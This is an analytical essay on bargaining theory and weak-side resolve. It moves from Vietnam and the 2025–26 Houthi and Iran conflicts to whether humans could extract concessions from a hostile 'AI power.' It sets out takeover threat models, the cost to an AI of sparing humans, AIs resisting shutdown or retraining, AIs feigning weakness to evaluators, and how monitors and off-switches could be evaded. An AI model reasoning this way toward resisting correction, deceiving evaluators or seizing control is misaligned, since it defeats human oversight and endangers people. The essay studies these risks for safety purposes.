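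Hardly any of the hundreds of participants in 100 international wars since 1816 had lost as much as 2 percent of their population in battle, and most of the exceptions fought in the world wars. In the Second World War, Germany and the Soviet Union each lost about 4.4 percent, and Japan lost 1.4 percent. The United States lost about 46,500 people in battle in Vietnam, or roughly 0.024 percent of its 1965 population. Relative to population, the Communists lost more than a hundred times as many.

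The Communist percentage depends on whom we count. Out of the whole population of both Vietnams, about 30 million, the loss falls to between 1.7 and 2 percent, which is still very high but less extraordinary. This is only a lower limit on the losses the Communists would have accepted, because they won before reaching their breaking point.

Mueller thought American planners had made a reasonable mistake. North Vietnam could have stopped fighting in the South and kept its own state, and there was little historical reason to expect it to accept such losses for a goal that was not essential to national survival. In a reply published with Mueller's article, the political scientist Richard Betts objected that the North saw the South as part of its own country. He thought unification was close to an absolute goal for Hanoi, while Washington weighed Vietnam against its other commitments. Betts considered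 this difference in stakes the main reason the Americans gave up first.

Betts convincingly explains the American decision, but stakes alone don't explain why the Vietnamese could bear so much. Japan surrendered after proportionately smaller battle losses, even though surrender put its whole future in its enemies' hands. Mueller notes that the comparison is imperfect, because Japan faced invasion and certain defeat. The difference may be that the Vietnamese still expected to win. Konrad Kellen, who studied interviews with Communist prisoners for the RAND Corporation, found that they hated the Americans and firmly believed they could not lose. Mueller also credits the Communists' disciplined and largely uncorrupt organisation, which could rebuild its units after terrible defeats.

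A people can have everything at stake and still lack organisation and hope. Its leaders may also be more willing to accept losses than those who will suffer them. Giap told an interviewer that life and death didn't matter, and his published speeches never discuss limiting casualties among his own forces. Mueller found that troops and civilians largely shared their leaders' determination, but other governments can't assume that their own troops and civilians would.

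Mueller suspected that the Communists might have broken at losses only slightly higher than those they suffered, at 4 or 5 percent of the population, or might have held out until they were close to extermination. Betts thought the United States could have won decisively only by obliterating North Vietnam, which he called barbaric, dangerous and pointless. So even the Communists' extraordinary willingness to suffer could succeed only against an opponent that would not go that far.

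### The American campaign against the Houthis

A recent case is harder to classify. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking commercial ships in the Red Sea in November 2023 in response to Israel's offensive in Gaza. The United States started a much heavier bombing campaign against them on 15 March 2025 and stopped on 6 May. In *What the End of the Houthi Campaign Means for U.S. Power*, Knights (2025) counts more than a thousand airstrikes in 52 days and calls the campaign's end untidy.

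Oman brokered the ceasefire. Knights says it required the Houthis to stop attacking American military ships, aircraft and drones. Will Smith of the Stimson Center writes in Inkstick's *Was US Military Action Against the Houthis Worth It* that the deal also covered commercial vessels. Neither mentions a promise to stop attacking Israel, and those attacks continued, according to ACLED's *Red Sea hall of mirrors*.

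One explanation is that the United States didn't care enough to continue. The Sana'a Center, a Yemeni research organisation, reported that the operation had cost more than $1 billion and that the Houthis had shot down seven drones worth about $200 million. The United States also lost two fighter jets in accidents at sea, and some Republicans had begun to question the point of the campaign. Yet $1 billion is about a tenth of one percent of annual American military spending. A government that stops after losing so little either has little at stake or thinks it has got what it needed.

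Other analysts emphasise the damage to the Houthis. According to JINSA's *Trump ditched Israel with surprise Houthi truce*, the bombing killed leaders and destroyed stockpiles, and resupply was becoming harder. Two Iranian officials told the *New York Times* that Iran had persuaded the Houthis to stop attacking American forces during its nuclear talks with Washington. If so, an outside power pressed the weaker side to settle. Ardemagni (2025), in *Balance of Power in Yemen After the US-Houthi Cease-Fire*, thinks the halt in fighting helped the Houthis by giving them time to make repairs.

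The Houthis' stakes are also unclear. *An Assessment of Operation Rough Rider* (Johnsen, 2025) argues that the Gaza war came at a convenient time for them, because a long truce in Yemen had kept them from seizing the territory they wanted there. Their most important interests were probably inside Yemen, and protecting those gave them a reason to stop provoking the United States. In the settlement, each side seems to have given up something it valued less than what it got. American ships gained some safety, and the Houthis kept their territory and could continue attacking Israel.

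The larger war between the United States and Iran has no result to explain yet. It began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, Shuker and Milburn (2026) attribute Iran's survival to a decentralised command system it had been developing since 2005, and its leverage to its ability to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which Washington had failed to plan for. On this account, Iran met the first and fourth conditions through years of preparation and a favourable location, as well as determination.

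In July they wrote that Iran was dictating the peace terms. In August, Atlantic Council's *Why Iran has not folded yet* (2026) warned that Iran's leaders would fight back before giving in, but that their position would weaken over time. By 4 December, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*, Iran was still insisting on seven conditions for reopening the strait. The United States was blockading Iranian ports and had guided more than 4,000 commercial vessels out of the Gulf. Both governments have held out so far, so it is too early to tell which is more resolved.

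### The conditions and the cases

The entries below are judgments, and "unclear" means that the evidence above doesn't settle the point.

| Case | Survived the first blow | Stronger side cared less | Stronger side held back | Could impose serious losses | Willing to bear heavy losses | Result for the weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omdurman, 1898 | No | Unclear | No | No | Yes | Defeat |
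| Hungary, 1956 | No | No | Unclear | No | Unclear | Defeat |
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | No | No | Unclear | No | Unclear | Defeat |
| Murid War, 1830–59 | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | Defeat after 29 years |
| South African War, 1899–1902 | Yes | Doubtful | No | Yes | Yes, until 1902 | Defeat |
| Vietnam, 1965–73 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | American withdrawal |
| Houthis, spring 2025 | Yes | Probably | Partly | To some extent | Unclear | Limited ceasefire |

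## Whether humans would have more at stake than an AI power

An AI power is an AI system, or a group of AI systems, with its own aims and the means to pursue them against human wishes. If weak states sometimes outlast strong ones because they have more to lose, humans might hope to outlast a stronger AI power for the same reason. This argument has four premises.

1. In a conflict with an AI power, humans would risk everything.
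2. The AI power would risk little.
3. The side that risks more will bear more before it gives way.
4. It can therefore extract concessions.

The first two premises are about stakes, and the word "risk" makes both ambiguous. A side can risk a lot because the outcome matters to it or because fighting would hurt it. In the bargaining model, an opponent's indifference helps the weaker side only if fighting would hurt that opponent, so humans are worse off if an AI power "risks little" because fighting would hardly hurt it.

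### What humans could lose

How much humans would lose in a defeat depends on what the winner did afterwards. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers a scenario in which misaligned AIs, whose aims go badly against their developers' intentions, have seized effectively all power. He guesses that about half of all living people would then die, on average across the possible outcomes, and that the chance of extinction is around 25 percent. He calls the subject very speculative.

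John Clark Levin, replying in 2026, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He thinks humans would fight back, so he doubts they would die off passively as a by-product of AI industry.

Survivors would still lose control of their future. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes an outcome in which humans live on but can flourish only as far as the resources AIs allot them allow. So humans would have nearly everything at stake in a contest over who controls the world, but much less in a narrower dispute, such as whether a company may retire one model. Stakes would also differ between people. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might spare people to keep human allies for a while. Those allies might expect to gain from its victory.

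People with everything at stake do not always have a reason to resist. If an AI power would kill everyone regardless, people would lose nothing by fighting. But if it offered to let them live in return for control, fighting would endanger the lives they were trying to protect, and many would probably submit. In bargaining terms, those lives are part of what humans could lose in a war, which makes humans readier to accept bad terms.

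### Comparing stakes across minds

In Fearon's model, each side weighs its losses from fighting only against its own stakes. We therefore don't need to settle the hard question of whether death matters more to a person than a lost galaxy would to a machine. If we multiplied all of an AI's values by a million, its losses and the prize would matter more to it by the same factor, and it would make the same choices. An AI that felt nothing could still have stakes in this sense, as long as it consistently gave up some things to get others. So even if humans cared far more about the Earth than an AI power did, this would give them no advantage if the AI could take the planet with small enough losses.

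### Two ways of caring less

How much an opponent cares about the thing in dispute is separate from how much it cares about the people it would harm. Britain cared little about Icelandic cod, but it had reasons not to kill Icelanders. Weak states have often relied on opponents who didn't much want what was in dispute and who were also reluctant to use their full force, or had to answer to voters and allies who objected.

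An AI power might not care about the prize or the people. Indifference to the prize would weaken its resolve because it would gain less by winning, while indifference to the people would strengthen its resolve because it would lose less by fighting. In the earlier example, a strong state that valued the prize at 10 and would lose 6 in a war left its opponent 0.375 of the prize. If 5.5 of that 6 came from revulsion at civilian deaths, an AI power without that revulsion would lose only 0.5, and the weak side would keep 0.10 of the prize.

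Indifference can also cause harm without any conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, make this point on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they note that many people like chimpanzees and hardly anyone hates them, but chimpanzees are endangered because other people want the land and the wood.

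An AI that doesn't care about people might still have a use for them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that an AI that takes a share of what humans produce has an "encompassing interest" in their welfare, because it harms itself when it harms them. If it were patient enough, it might limit its own share to give people a reason to produce more.

The argument works only while humans are a good use of the resources they live on. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky denies that they would be. Economic theory shows that a more productive country still gains by trading with a less productive one, but it assumes that the less productive one continues to exist. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but it wasn't always worth paying for their hay. An AI power could likewise get more from the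 Earth's sunlight by using it directly than by leaving it to humans and trading with them. This seems right for an AI that can replace human labour cheaply. Until an AI can do that, it would have something to lose by killing its workers.

### What different AIs could have at stake

How much an AI power would have at stake depends on its aims and on what humans were asking of it. Humans could satisfy some aims while giving up almost nothing. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) gives the example of an AI that wants a high score from its grader. Its developers could give it that score on the condition that they don't catch it undermining their control. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* contrasts AIs of roughly this kind with "classic schemers", whose aims require control of the whole world's resources.

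An AI may care only about something that humans could easily give it. If it wants only a high score and isn't getting one, it has everything at stake by its own measure. Humans can easily settle with it because they give up little by granting the score, but that doesn't mean the AI is willing to go without it.

An AI that has what it wants also has something to lose. Suppose a bargain with its developers gives it 99 percent of what it could hope for, and it is 95 percent sure that they will keep their side. By Redwood Research's reasoning, it should rebel only if it thinks its chance of success is above about 94 percent. A vastly more powerful AI might be that confident, so Redwood Research doesn't expect such bargains to work indefinitely.

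Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would ever be content with a little. They argue that if it had many aims, a single one without a limit would make it want everything. Even an AI whose only aim was to paint one car red could use more resources to make sure the car was red and to defend it against anyone who might repaint it.

They are probably right that such an AI would always have some use for more resources. But an AI can have an aim it can never fully satisfy and still gain very little from another galaxy. Wanting to be slightly more certain about a car is a weak reason to start a war in which it might lose the car. Their other point is harder to answer. An AI that needed only a few solar systems would still start on Earth, and if it cared nothing for humans, it might make the planet uninhabitable while gathering what it needed.

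AIs with open-ended aims, by contrast, value each additional galaxy about as much as the last. The Earth is a tiny share of what they could reach, so they would lose hardly anything by leaving it to humans. But if humans demanded that they stop expanding or accept being shut down, they would lose nearly everything by complying. They would therefore have most reason to resist the demands that would protect humans best, such as keeping a working off-switch. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* treats disputes over such demands as disputes over power itself.

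Shutdown or retraining would also threaten AIs with much smaller aims, because either would put most aims out of reach. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and MacAskill imagine a misaligned AI whose goal is to make paperclips. If it began making them openly, its developers would soon modify it or shut it down, so it would have "little to lose" by rebelling, even if rebellion would probably fail. This AI risks little by fighting but has everything at stake in the outcome, whereas the argument that humans would have more resolve requires an AI that risks a lot by fighting and has little at stake in the outcome.

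To prevent rebellion, Thornley and MacAskill propose paying AIs to cooperate and training them to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. Suppose an AI thinks it has an even chance of taking over the universe. If it values every unit equally, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe. In their main example of a risk-averse AI, about $394 in total, or around 10 cents a day, would be enough, even if the AI thought there was only a 51 percent chance that humans would pay.

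The two AIs face the same gamble for the same prize, but the risk-averse one gets nearly all the value it can from the first few hundred dollars. The calculation does not compare the AI's values with human values. The offer fails even with a risk-averse AI if the AI thinks a successful rebellion is more likely than payment. The proposal is therefore meant for AIs that are not yet powerful enough to be almost sure of winning, and it depends on training that Thornley and MacAskill have only sketched so far.

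Humans might also find it hard to learn what an AI power's aims were. When a Redwood Research author offered Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, various rewards to find out what it wanted, it generally denied having preferences. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose between the options, which included a $50 donation to charity, and in the other it refused. The author didn't know how far to believe its answers, which an AI with ambitious aims would also have good reason to give.

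### What it would cost to spare humans

The best support for the premise that an AI power would risk little comes from estimates of how little it would give up by leaving humans alive. But Soares (2023) argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI wholly indifferent to humans would kill them anyway. He reasoned that it could use the energy in the biosphere, that the Earth would freeze if it enclosed the Sun to collect all the light, and that humans who had built one superintelligence might build another that could threaten the first. The AI could take the Earth as well as the rest of the universe, without having to choose between them.

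Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Soares should put numbers on these gains. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Sparing them would set the AI back mainly by slowing industrial growth, which he thought would mean a delay of something more like a month than a year. He argued that even a faint preference about humans would outweigh losses this small. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or honouring gods they don't believe in.

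Later estimates of the cost are similar, although they measure different things.

| Source | What the AI would give up | Estimated share | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Resources gained by killing humans | One trillionth to one billionth | The AI is secure, and the delay is nearer a month than a year |
| Yudkowsky | The sunlight that reaches the Earth | One part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output | The AI encloses the Sun and leaves a gap; delay doesn't count |
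| Greenblatt | Faster expansion, to keep humans physically alive | Probably well under one billionth | The delay is under a year, and the AI is patient and not in a race |
| Greenblatt | Faster expansion, to keep humans only as digital copies | Perhaps one trillionth | People can continue as software |

A rough calculation supports the figures for delay. If an AI could keep expanding for ten billion years, a one-year delay would use up about one ten-billionth of that time. But these figures apply only to an AI that values the distant future almost as much as the present. Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI might count a month's delay as a much greater loss, but that it would also have less reason to seize power and would be more willing to accept a deal. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, however, warns that short-sighted AIs would take resources in especially harmful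 ways. These views are compatible, since impatience could make an AI less likely to seek control but more destructive if it already had it.

Yudkowsky's figure comes from his argument that an AI would not give humans resources merely because they needed so little. He writes that leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would be like asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170 billion, and Arnault refuses such requests. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another page on the book's website, applies the argument to the 800 gigawatts that eight billion human bodies need. An AI would provide that power only if it preferred keeping humans alive to every other use of the power.

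Both sides accept that the share is tiny and that an AI with no motive to give it up wouldn't do so. They disagree about whether an AI would have a motive. Soares told Christiano that his own post covered only AIs that were completely indifferent. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he expected it to replace them with a version it liked better. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* (2024) described the exchange as unresolved.

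Greenblatt's 2025 notes are the most detailed attempt to settle the question. He thinks it perhaps 85 percent likely that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, which might come from their own preferences or from trade with others who cared. But he sees a 20 percent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, because the AI was impatient, caught up in a race, or never got round to it. Together these give about a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. In 2023 he put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people at 50 percent, and he later lowered it to around 20 percent. These are considered guesses, and they could easily change again.

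There is also an assumption behind the word "small". Someone might care enough about humans to give up a billionth of their own resources to keep humans alive, however much they had. But an AI could slightly prefer a living Earth to a dead one and still prefer one more galaxy to either, in which case it would never give up a galaxy to save the Earth, no matter how many it owned. Greenblatt has the first attitude in mind. Humans often show it, but nobody has established that AIs would.

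*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* suggests that a superintelligence might spare its creators even if it felt no kindness toward them. It might someday meet aliens, or suspect that it was living in a simulation, and worry that someone powerful could judge it by how it had treated humans. But the essay acknowledges that killing humans and faking evidence of their welfare might take fewer resources than keeping them alive.

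Even if one of these motives exists, it helps humans much less in war than in peace. Greenblatt thinks an extremely small motive could stop an AI from killing people as a side effect of building factories, but wouldn't do much to save them if killing them made a takeover more likely to succeed. Christiano also thought that a relatively weak AI might kill many people because it had no other safe way to stop them resisting, or might carry out threats to make them back down. An AI power that humans could seriously hurt would therefore have more reason both to bargain with them and to kill them.

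If the Earth is a tiny fraction of what an AI hopes to gain, and the AI weighs each outcome by its probability, then whether it should attack humans depends almost entirely on which course is safer. Suppose the Earth is worth one billionth of the total. If attacking carried a one-in-a-million risk of losing everything, the expected loss would be a thousand times the Earth's value, and the AI should leave humans alone. But if leaving them alone carried a two-in-a-million risk that they would build a rival that defeated it, the AI should attack.

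Soares thinks an AI power would find it easier to destroy humanity than to police it well enough to prevent a rival. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could make itself safe from humans using less than a trillionth of its resources. If Soares is right, an AI power would have a great deal at stake in any conflict with humans, much as American leaders came to see a distant war in Vietnam as close to vital. Christiano's view fits the premise that an AI power would have little at stake, but an AI that secure would also have little to fear from human resistance.

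### Rival AI powers

The estimated losses could be much larger if several AI powers are competing. A month's delay might lose a single dominant AI less than a billionth of what it could eventually reach. If the same delay let a rival take an extra 1 percent of everything, the loss would be at least ten million times as large. Christiano considered war between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, because an AI fighting an equal might need whatever it could take from humans to win.

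Yielding to humans could also hurt an AI power in its dealings with other AI powers. If it gave up data centres or agreed to slow its growth, it would be weaker the next time it bargained with a rival, and its rivals might conclude that it gives in under pressure. A concession that looked trivial between the AI and humans could therefore be too damaging for it to make.

AI powers might avoid this by settling with one another, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that the AIs would have no reason to include humans. AIs might be able to check that promises were sincere by inspecting each other's minds, or jointly build a successor they all trusted, and humans could do neither. Taking human property also need not damage an AI's reputation among other AIs, just as people don't think a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from his own hens.

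AIs might not be able to verify each other's intentions, especially if one was better at deception than the others. If they could, a settlement between them would remove much of the pressure to hurry. The share of their resources they would give up by sparing humans would then fall back towards a billionth, though they would still need some reason to give it up.

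## Whether humans could turn higher stakes into leverage over an AI power

The argument's third premise is that humans would endure more than an AI power before giving way, because they would have more at stake. The fourth is that holding out would win them concessions. Both premises assume that endurance can decide the contest, and whether it can depends heavily on how powerful the AI is.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) calls an AI low-power if humans can switch it off and high-power if it could overpower humanity while losing almost nothing. Humans don't need leverage over a low-power AI, and a high-power AI would have little reason to bargain. The paper classes today's AI as low-power. It focuses on the wide range between the two groups, where an AI has some chance of escaping human control but would risk a lot by trying.

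### Bargaining with an AI of roughly human ability

The philosopher Simon Goldstein examines the same range in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He considers AI that has broadly human abilities, can reason strategically and has goals that conflict with ours. He leaves out much stronger systems because he thinks bargaining theory would apply to them no better than it applies to people stepping on ant-hills. The AI side could be a single system, many copies acting together, or AIs inside an existing country fighting something like a civil war, so it wouldn't need a government of its own.

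In his version of the bargaining model, war destroys part of the resources and the winner takes the rest. If war would destroy 20 percent of the resources and humans had a 10 percent chance of winning, a settlement could give them between 8 and 28 percent. If war would destroy only 1 percent, the most they could get would fall to about 11 percent.

This calculation doesn't include either side's stakes. Fearon divided each side's costs by the value it placed on the prize, whereas Goldstein assumes that war destroys the same fraction of the prize whoever wins. His model therefore explains why both sides should want a settlement, but it doesn't imply that humans would get better terms because they care more.

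Even so, Goldstein thinks war would be relatively likely, partly because the two sides would disagree about who would win. An AI's test scores can't be converted into its chance of military victory. There would be no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, the fighting might be mostly digital, and nobody can see in detail how an AI plans. The two sides might also analyse the same data differently, and both would have reasons to bluff. Goldstein expects many humans to be overconfident because they will think of AIs as permanently docile.

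Suppose humans think they have a 50 percent chance of winning a war, the AI power thinks it has a 95 percent chance, and both expect the war to destroy 20 percent of the resources in dispute. Humans will insist on at least 40 percent of the resources and the AI on at least 76 percent, so no division can satisfy both.

Judging resolve would also be hard, probably more so for humans than for an AI power. An AI power could study how people behaved in Algeria and Vietnam, but humans would have no such record of what makes an AI power stop fighting. Lindsay (2024) argues in *The More Dismal Science* that when human states send machines instead of soldiers, they don't show that they are willing to suffer, so their opponents may doubt their resolve. Humans attacked by an AI power's expendable drones might likewise wrongly conclude that it was close to giving up.

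Goldstein also worries that the two sides would have no obvious point at which to stop escalating. Human enemies have often limited their wars by stopping at a coastline, sparing civilians or not using gas, usually because each side had something similar to protect. An AI power might have no civilians or cities of its own, and its data centres might be inside human cities. Humans would then have little to offer in return for its restraint. This matters for the argument about resolve because weak sides have usually survived only when the stronger side held back.

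### Bargains that growing power would undo

An AI power would probably also become stronger after making a deal. Goldstein's reasons for expecting this are that developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems may increasingly improve other AI systems. Humans would know that the terms agreed today might not hold after the next jump in ability. Sudden jumps are especially dangerous because gradual change leaves time to adjust the terms.

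Humans might therefore be tempted to fight early. One of Goldstein's examples of this is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. The temptation would be greatest while humans could still expect to win. If they waited until their chances were very poor, they would be more likely to accept steadily worse settlements.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models bargaining between humans and AI over two periods. Humans can halt the development of more capable AI and keep their present bargain, or let it continue and bargain again with a stronger AI. They halt if they expect the later bargain to give them less. Both sides may lose if humans halt, because the stronger AI might have produced enough to make everyone better off. A binding promise about how to divide what the stronger AI produces would solve the problem, but that AI might outwit whoever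 enforced the promise. Mohseni therefore thinks humans should secure such promises while they still have leverage.

Humans would also need to know when to halt an AI, and a capable AI would have a reason to mislead them. Suppose an AI values being allowed to continue at 10, and evaluators have a 30 percent chance of catching it if it pretends to be weaker than it is. Pretending is then worthwhile if the AI gives up less than 7 in value by doing so. In Mohseni's model, this holds for both well-meaning and hostile AIs, as long as they value continuing, so catching an AI pretending wouldn't show that it was hostile. Humans might halt a harmless system, or miss the last chance to halt one.

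Compromise would be unusually hard over anything that itself shifts power. Besides an off-switch, Goldstein mentions self-improvement. Letting an AI improve itself to a limited degree would mean accepting a limited loss of human power.

His proposals for peace follow from these diagnoses. Humans could measure AI abilities better, cap their growth, and run war games. To create shared limits, they could design AIs to be more like people or give them a territory, for which he suggests Antarctica. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of publishing price lists, which here might match each human city to a particular computing cluster. Other proposals would bring AIs into democratic institutions, encourage trade with them, or make them so different from one another that they would struggle to unite.

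Some of these proposals conflict. AIs that can't unite are less dangerous, but no single one could make a deal on behalf of the rest. Territory would give an AI power something to lose, but also a place to build weapons. The cap on abilities seems the most useful, but by Goldstein's reasoning AIs would be reluctant to agree to it, so humans would probably have to impose it before they needed the AIs' agreement.

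### What humans could withhold or damage

Mohseni finds that humans can have two kinds of leverage over an AI that cares nothing for them. They can withhold something it depends on, or damage it if bargaining fails. Such an AI would leave them at most the share of its output that it would lose without their help, plus the share they could destroy.

Suppose an AI could produce 70 percent of its maximum output without human help, and humans could destroy another 10 percent. It would accept any deal that left humans up to 40 percent of the output. Once it no longer needed human help, the limit would fall to 10 percent. If its output then grew tenfold while the amount humans could destroy stayed the same, the limit would be 1 percent. An AI that bargained well would concede less than these limits.

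A small share of resources might still be enough for humans. In Mohseni's formula, if AI made resources twenty times as productive in human hands, humans would be as well off as before with 5 percent of them. But the formula also implies that resolve achieves little by itself. Resolve matters only because strikes and sabotage hurt the people who carry them out, who must be willing to keep going. Even a population willing to suffer anything would get nothing from an indifferent AI that it could neither help nor harm.

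Forecasts of how long AI systems will depend on humans differ widely. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, and the journalist Timothy Lee debate when AI systems could run the mines, power plants, chip factories and robots they need even if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, and calls five to ten years plausible in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

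Cotra believes manufacturers are producing thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, while Lee talks of needing 100 million to a billion capable ones. If production started at 10,000 a year, doubled every year, and no robot ever wore out, the total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year. Lee doesn't think today's robots really count toward that total, because they lack the dexterity and durability of a human body. Cotra thinks their main weakness is their software, which could improve much faster than factories can expand.

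Chip factories also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could rediscover it by trial and error. She seems right about the incentives, and if so, ordinary commercial automation would erode human leverage without any AI planning it.

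Before AI became fully independent of human labor, there might be a period when it made all the decisions and people did the remaining physical work, following instructions through earpieces. Lee guesses that this would take tens of millions of people, in places such as a mine in Chile. Cotra wonders whether thousands might be enough. The number matters for human leverage because an AI power could bribe or imprison a few thousand workers far more easily than it could control tens of millions.

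Humans would also have to act together. In Mohseni's model, if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several similar groups, the groups undercut one another and none gains by threatening to refuse. Britain's landing ban similarly failed because Iceland found other buyers for its fish. A small group that controlled something irreplaceable, such as the most advanced chip factories, would have leverage. But it could use that leverage for itself, leaving everyone else dependent on how the group treated them.

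Humans could also gain leverage by threatening damage. Salib and Goldstein point out that an off-switch doesn't need to be perfectly reliable to make an attack risky for an AI. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if humans were losing. Humans can live without these chips, so carrying out the threat would harm them much less than burning crops harms an army's own people.

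This is the most promising idea for a weaker side, because it makes victory less valuable to the AI. But an AI power that had already stockpiled chips, or could rebuild the factories, would lose less. Humans would also have to reveal enough about the system to make it a deterrent, which would help the AI find and disable it. Lindsay describes the same dilemma for human states whose weapons depend on secrecy.

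### Whether endurance would have time to matter

People defending their lives would probably accept great losses, at least if they thought resistance could succeed. But that willingness helps only if the conflict lasts, and Salib and Goldstein give reasons why it might not. Either side would want its attack to disable the other permanently, because a partial success could let the other recover and strike back. For instance, an AI that killed a single company's chief executive could expect the rest of humanity to respond. Fear of being attacked also gives each side a reason to strike first.

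An AI power's dependence on humans could slow it down. If it still needed power-station crews and chip engineers, it couldn't safely kill or scatter them, and it might need years of building to take over their work. In that case humans might at least survive the first attack.

Even then, delay might help the AI. Suppose an AI power, like the strong state in the earlier war-of-attrition example, values the prize at 10 and at first loses 1 a month, but reduces its losses by a fifth each month as it repairs damage and replaces human workers. Its losses would never total more than 5, so it would never have to stop. In Mack's theory, delay helps the weak side because opposition to the war grows, but here it would help humans only if their resistance could stop the AI from becoming more independent.

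### Divisions within an AI power, and outside help

France left Algeria because French people disagreed about the war, and an AI power might have no equivalent of the French public. Salib and Goldstein note that millions of copies of one system, if they had identical goals and could coordinate, would in effect be a single decision-maker. It would have no conscripts or grieving families. Lindsay cites evidence that militants under drone attack tend to turn against civilians, apparently because they can't make the drones' owners suffer by fighting the drones, but humans fighting an AI power might have nobody to turn against.

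AIs of different designs might disagree, and some might care about humans. Goldstein borrows an example from Schelling to show how such divisions could help the weaker side: a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if its members can't coordinate. But Mohseni argues that a sympathetic faction might not last, because AIs that leave resources to humans have less to copy themselves with than AIs that keep everything. Suppose the sympathetic AIs leave humans 5 percent of their resources. If monitors catch a fifth of the selfish AIs and take half their resources, selfish AIs lose 10 percent on average, and the sympathetic ones survive. But if monitors catch only one in twenty, selfish AIs lose just 2.5 percent on average, less than the sympathetic ones give up, and they gradually take over.

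This result assumes that AIs spread in proportion to the resources they keep, which might not be true if developers still chose which systems to copy. An AI power might then even have something like a home front, made up of the companies, customers and officials whose cooperation it needed. Humans could try to turn these groups against the AI, but the AI could also use them to divide its human opponents, who would probably be less united than it was.

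A rival AI power or a state that uses AI might also help humans, as NATO helped Iceland. The comparison holds only if the outside power wants something from humans, and the hostile AI power either wants something from the outside power or fears it.

A rival AI might want human help while its struggle with the hostile AI was close. But in Mohseni's model, competition between AIs can't raise the human share very far, because each AI will offer no more for human cooperation than that cooperation adds to its output. That amount falls to zero once the AI no longer needs human help. A rival might still protect humans to keep their resources from its enemy, but it could just as easily take those resources itself.

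A state that controlled powerful AI of its own seems a better candidate, because its human leaders and citizens would have their own reasons to resist a hostile AI power. Such a state could protect people who had no leverage, and Goldstein suggests that countries could commit in advance to intervene if AIs tried to seize a weak state. The protection would last only as long as the state controlled its AI, and Mohseni observes that everyone else would then depend on how much the people in charge cared about them. Iceland, by contrast, could threaten to close a base that its protectors needed.

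### Legal rights and the need for human cooperation

An AI power that needed people to work willingly couldn't get everything it wanted by force. Salib and Goldstein base their case for peace on this need. They begin with current law, which treats AI systems as property. A company has strong reason to retrain or delete an AI whose goals differ from its own, which gives the AI strong reason to resist. Threatening to punish the AI does little to deter it, because it already expects to be retrained or deleted.

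They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if both hold back. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither attacked than if both did. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

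Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Humans and AIs could then make many small deals that courts could enforce, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 deals each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking. They argue that these rights work better than a right not to be deleted, which humans would be tempted to withdraw because it benefits AIs but leaves humans worse off.

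They ignore that future gains may be worth less than present ones, and say that including this discount would generally just mean more deals were needed. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each deal is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth only 3,000, which is less than the payoff from attacking. A 0.1 percent chance at each deal that the AI becomes strong enough to stop trading has the same effect. With these numbers, the discount and the risk together must stay below 0.06 percent per deal. The payoffs are invented, and more valuable deals would raise that limit, but the example shows how the prospect of growing AI power could undermine trade long before that power arrived.

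Trade also requires humans to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and is better than people at every task. If computer chips limit its work, it may still hire people to maintain its servers, because using chips to control robots would take them away from the search for primes. People don't need advanced chips to live, so employing them uses up little that the AI wants. If energy is the limit instead, people consume energy that the AI could use to find primes, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would prefer to let them starve.

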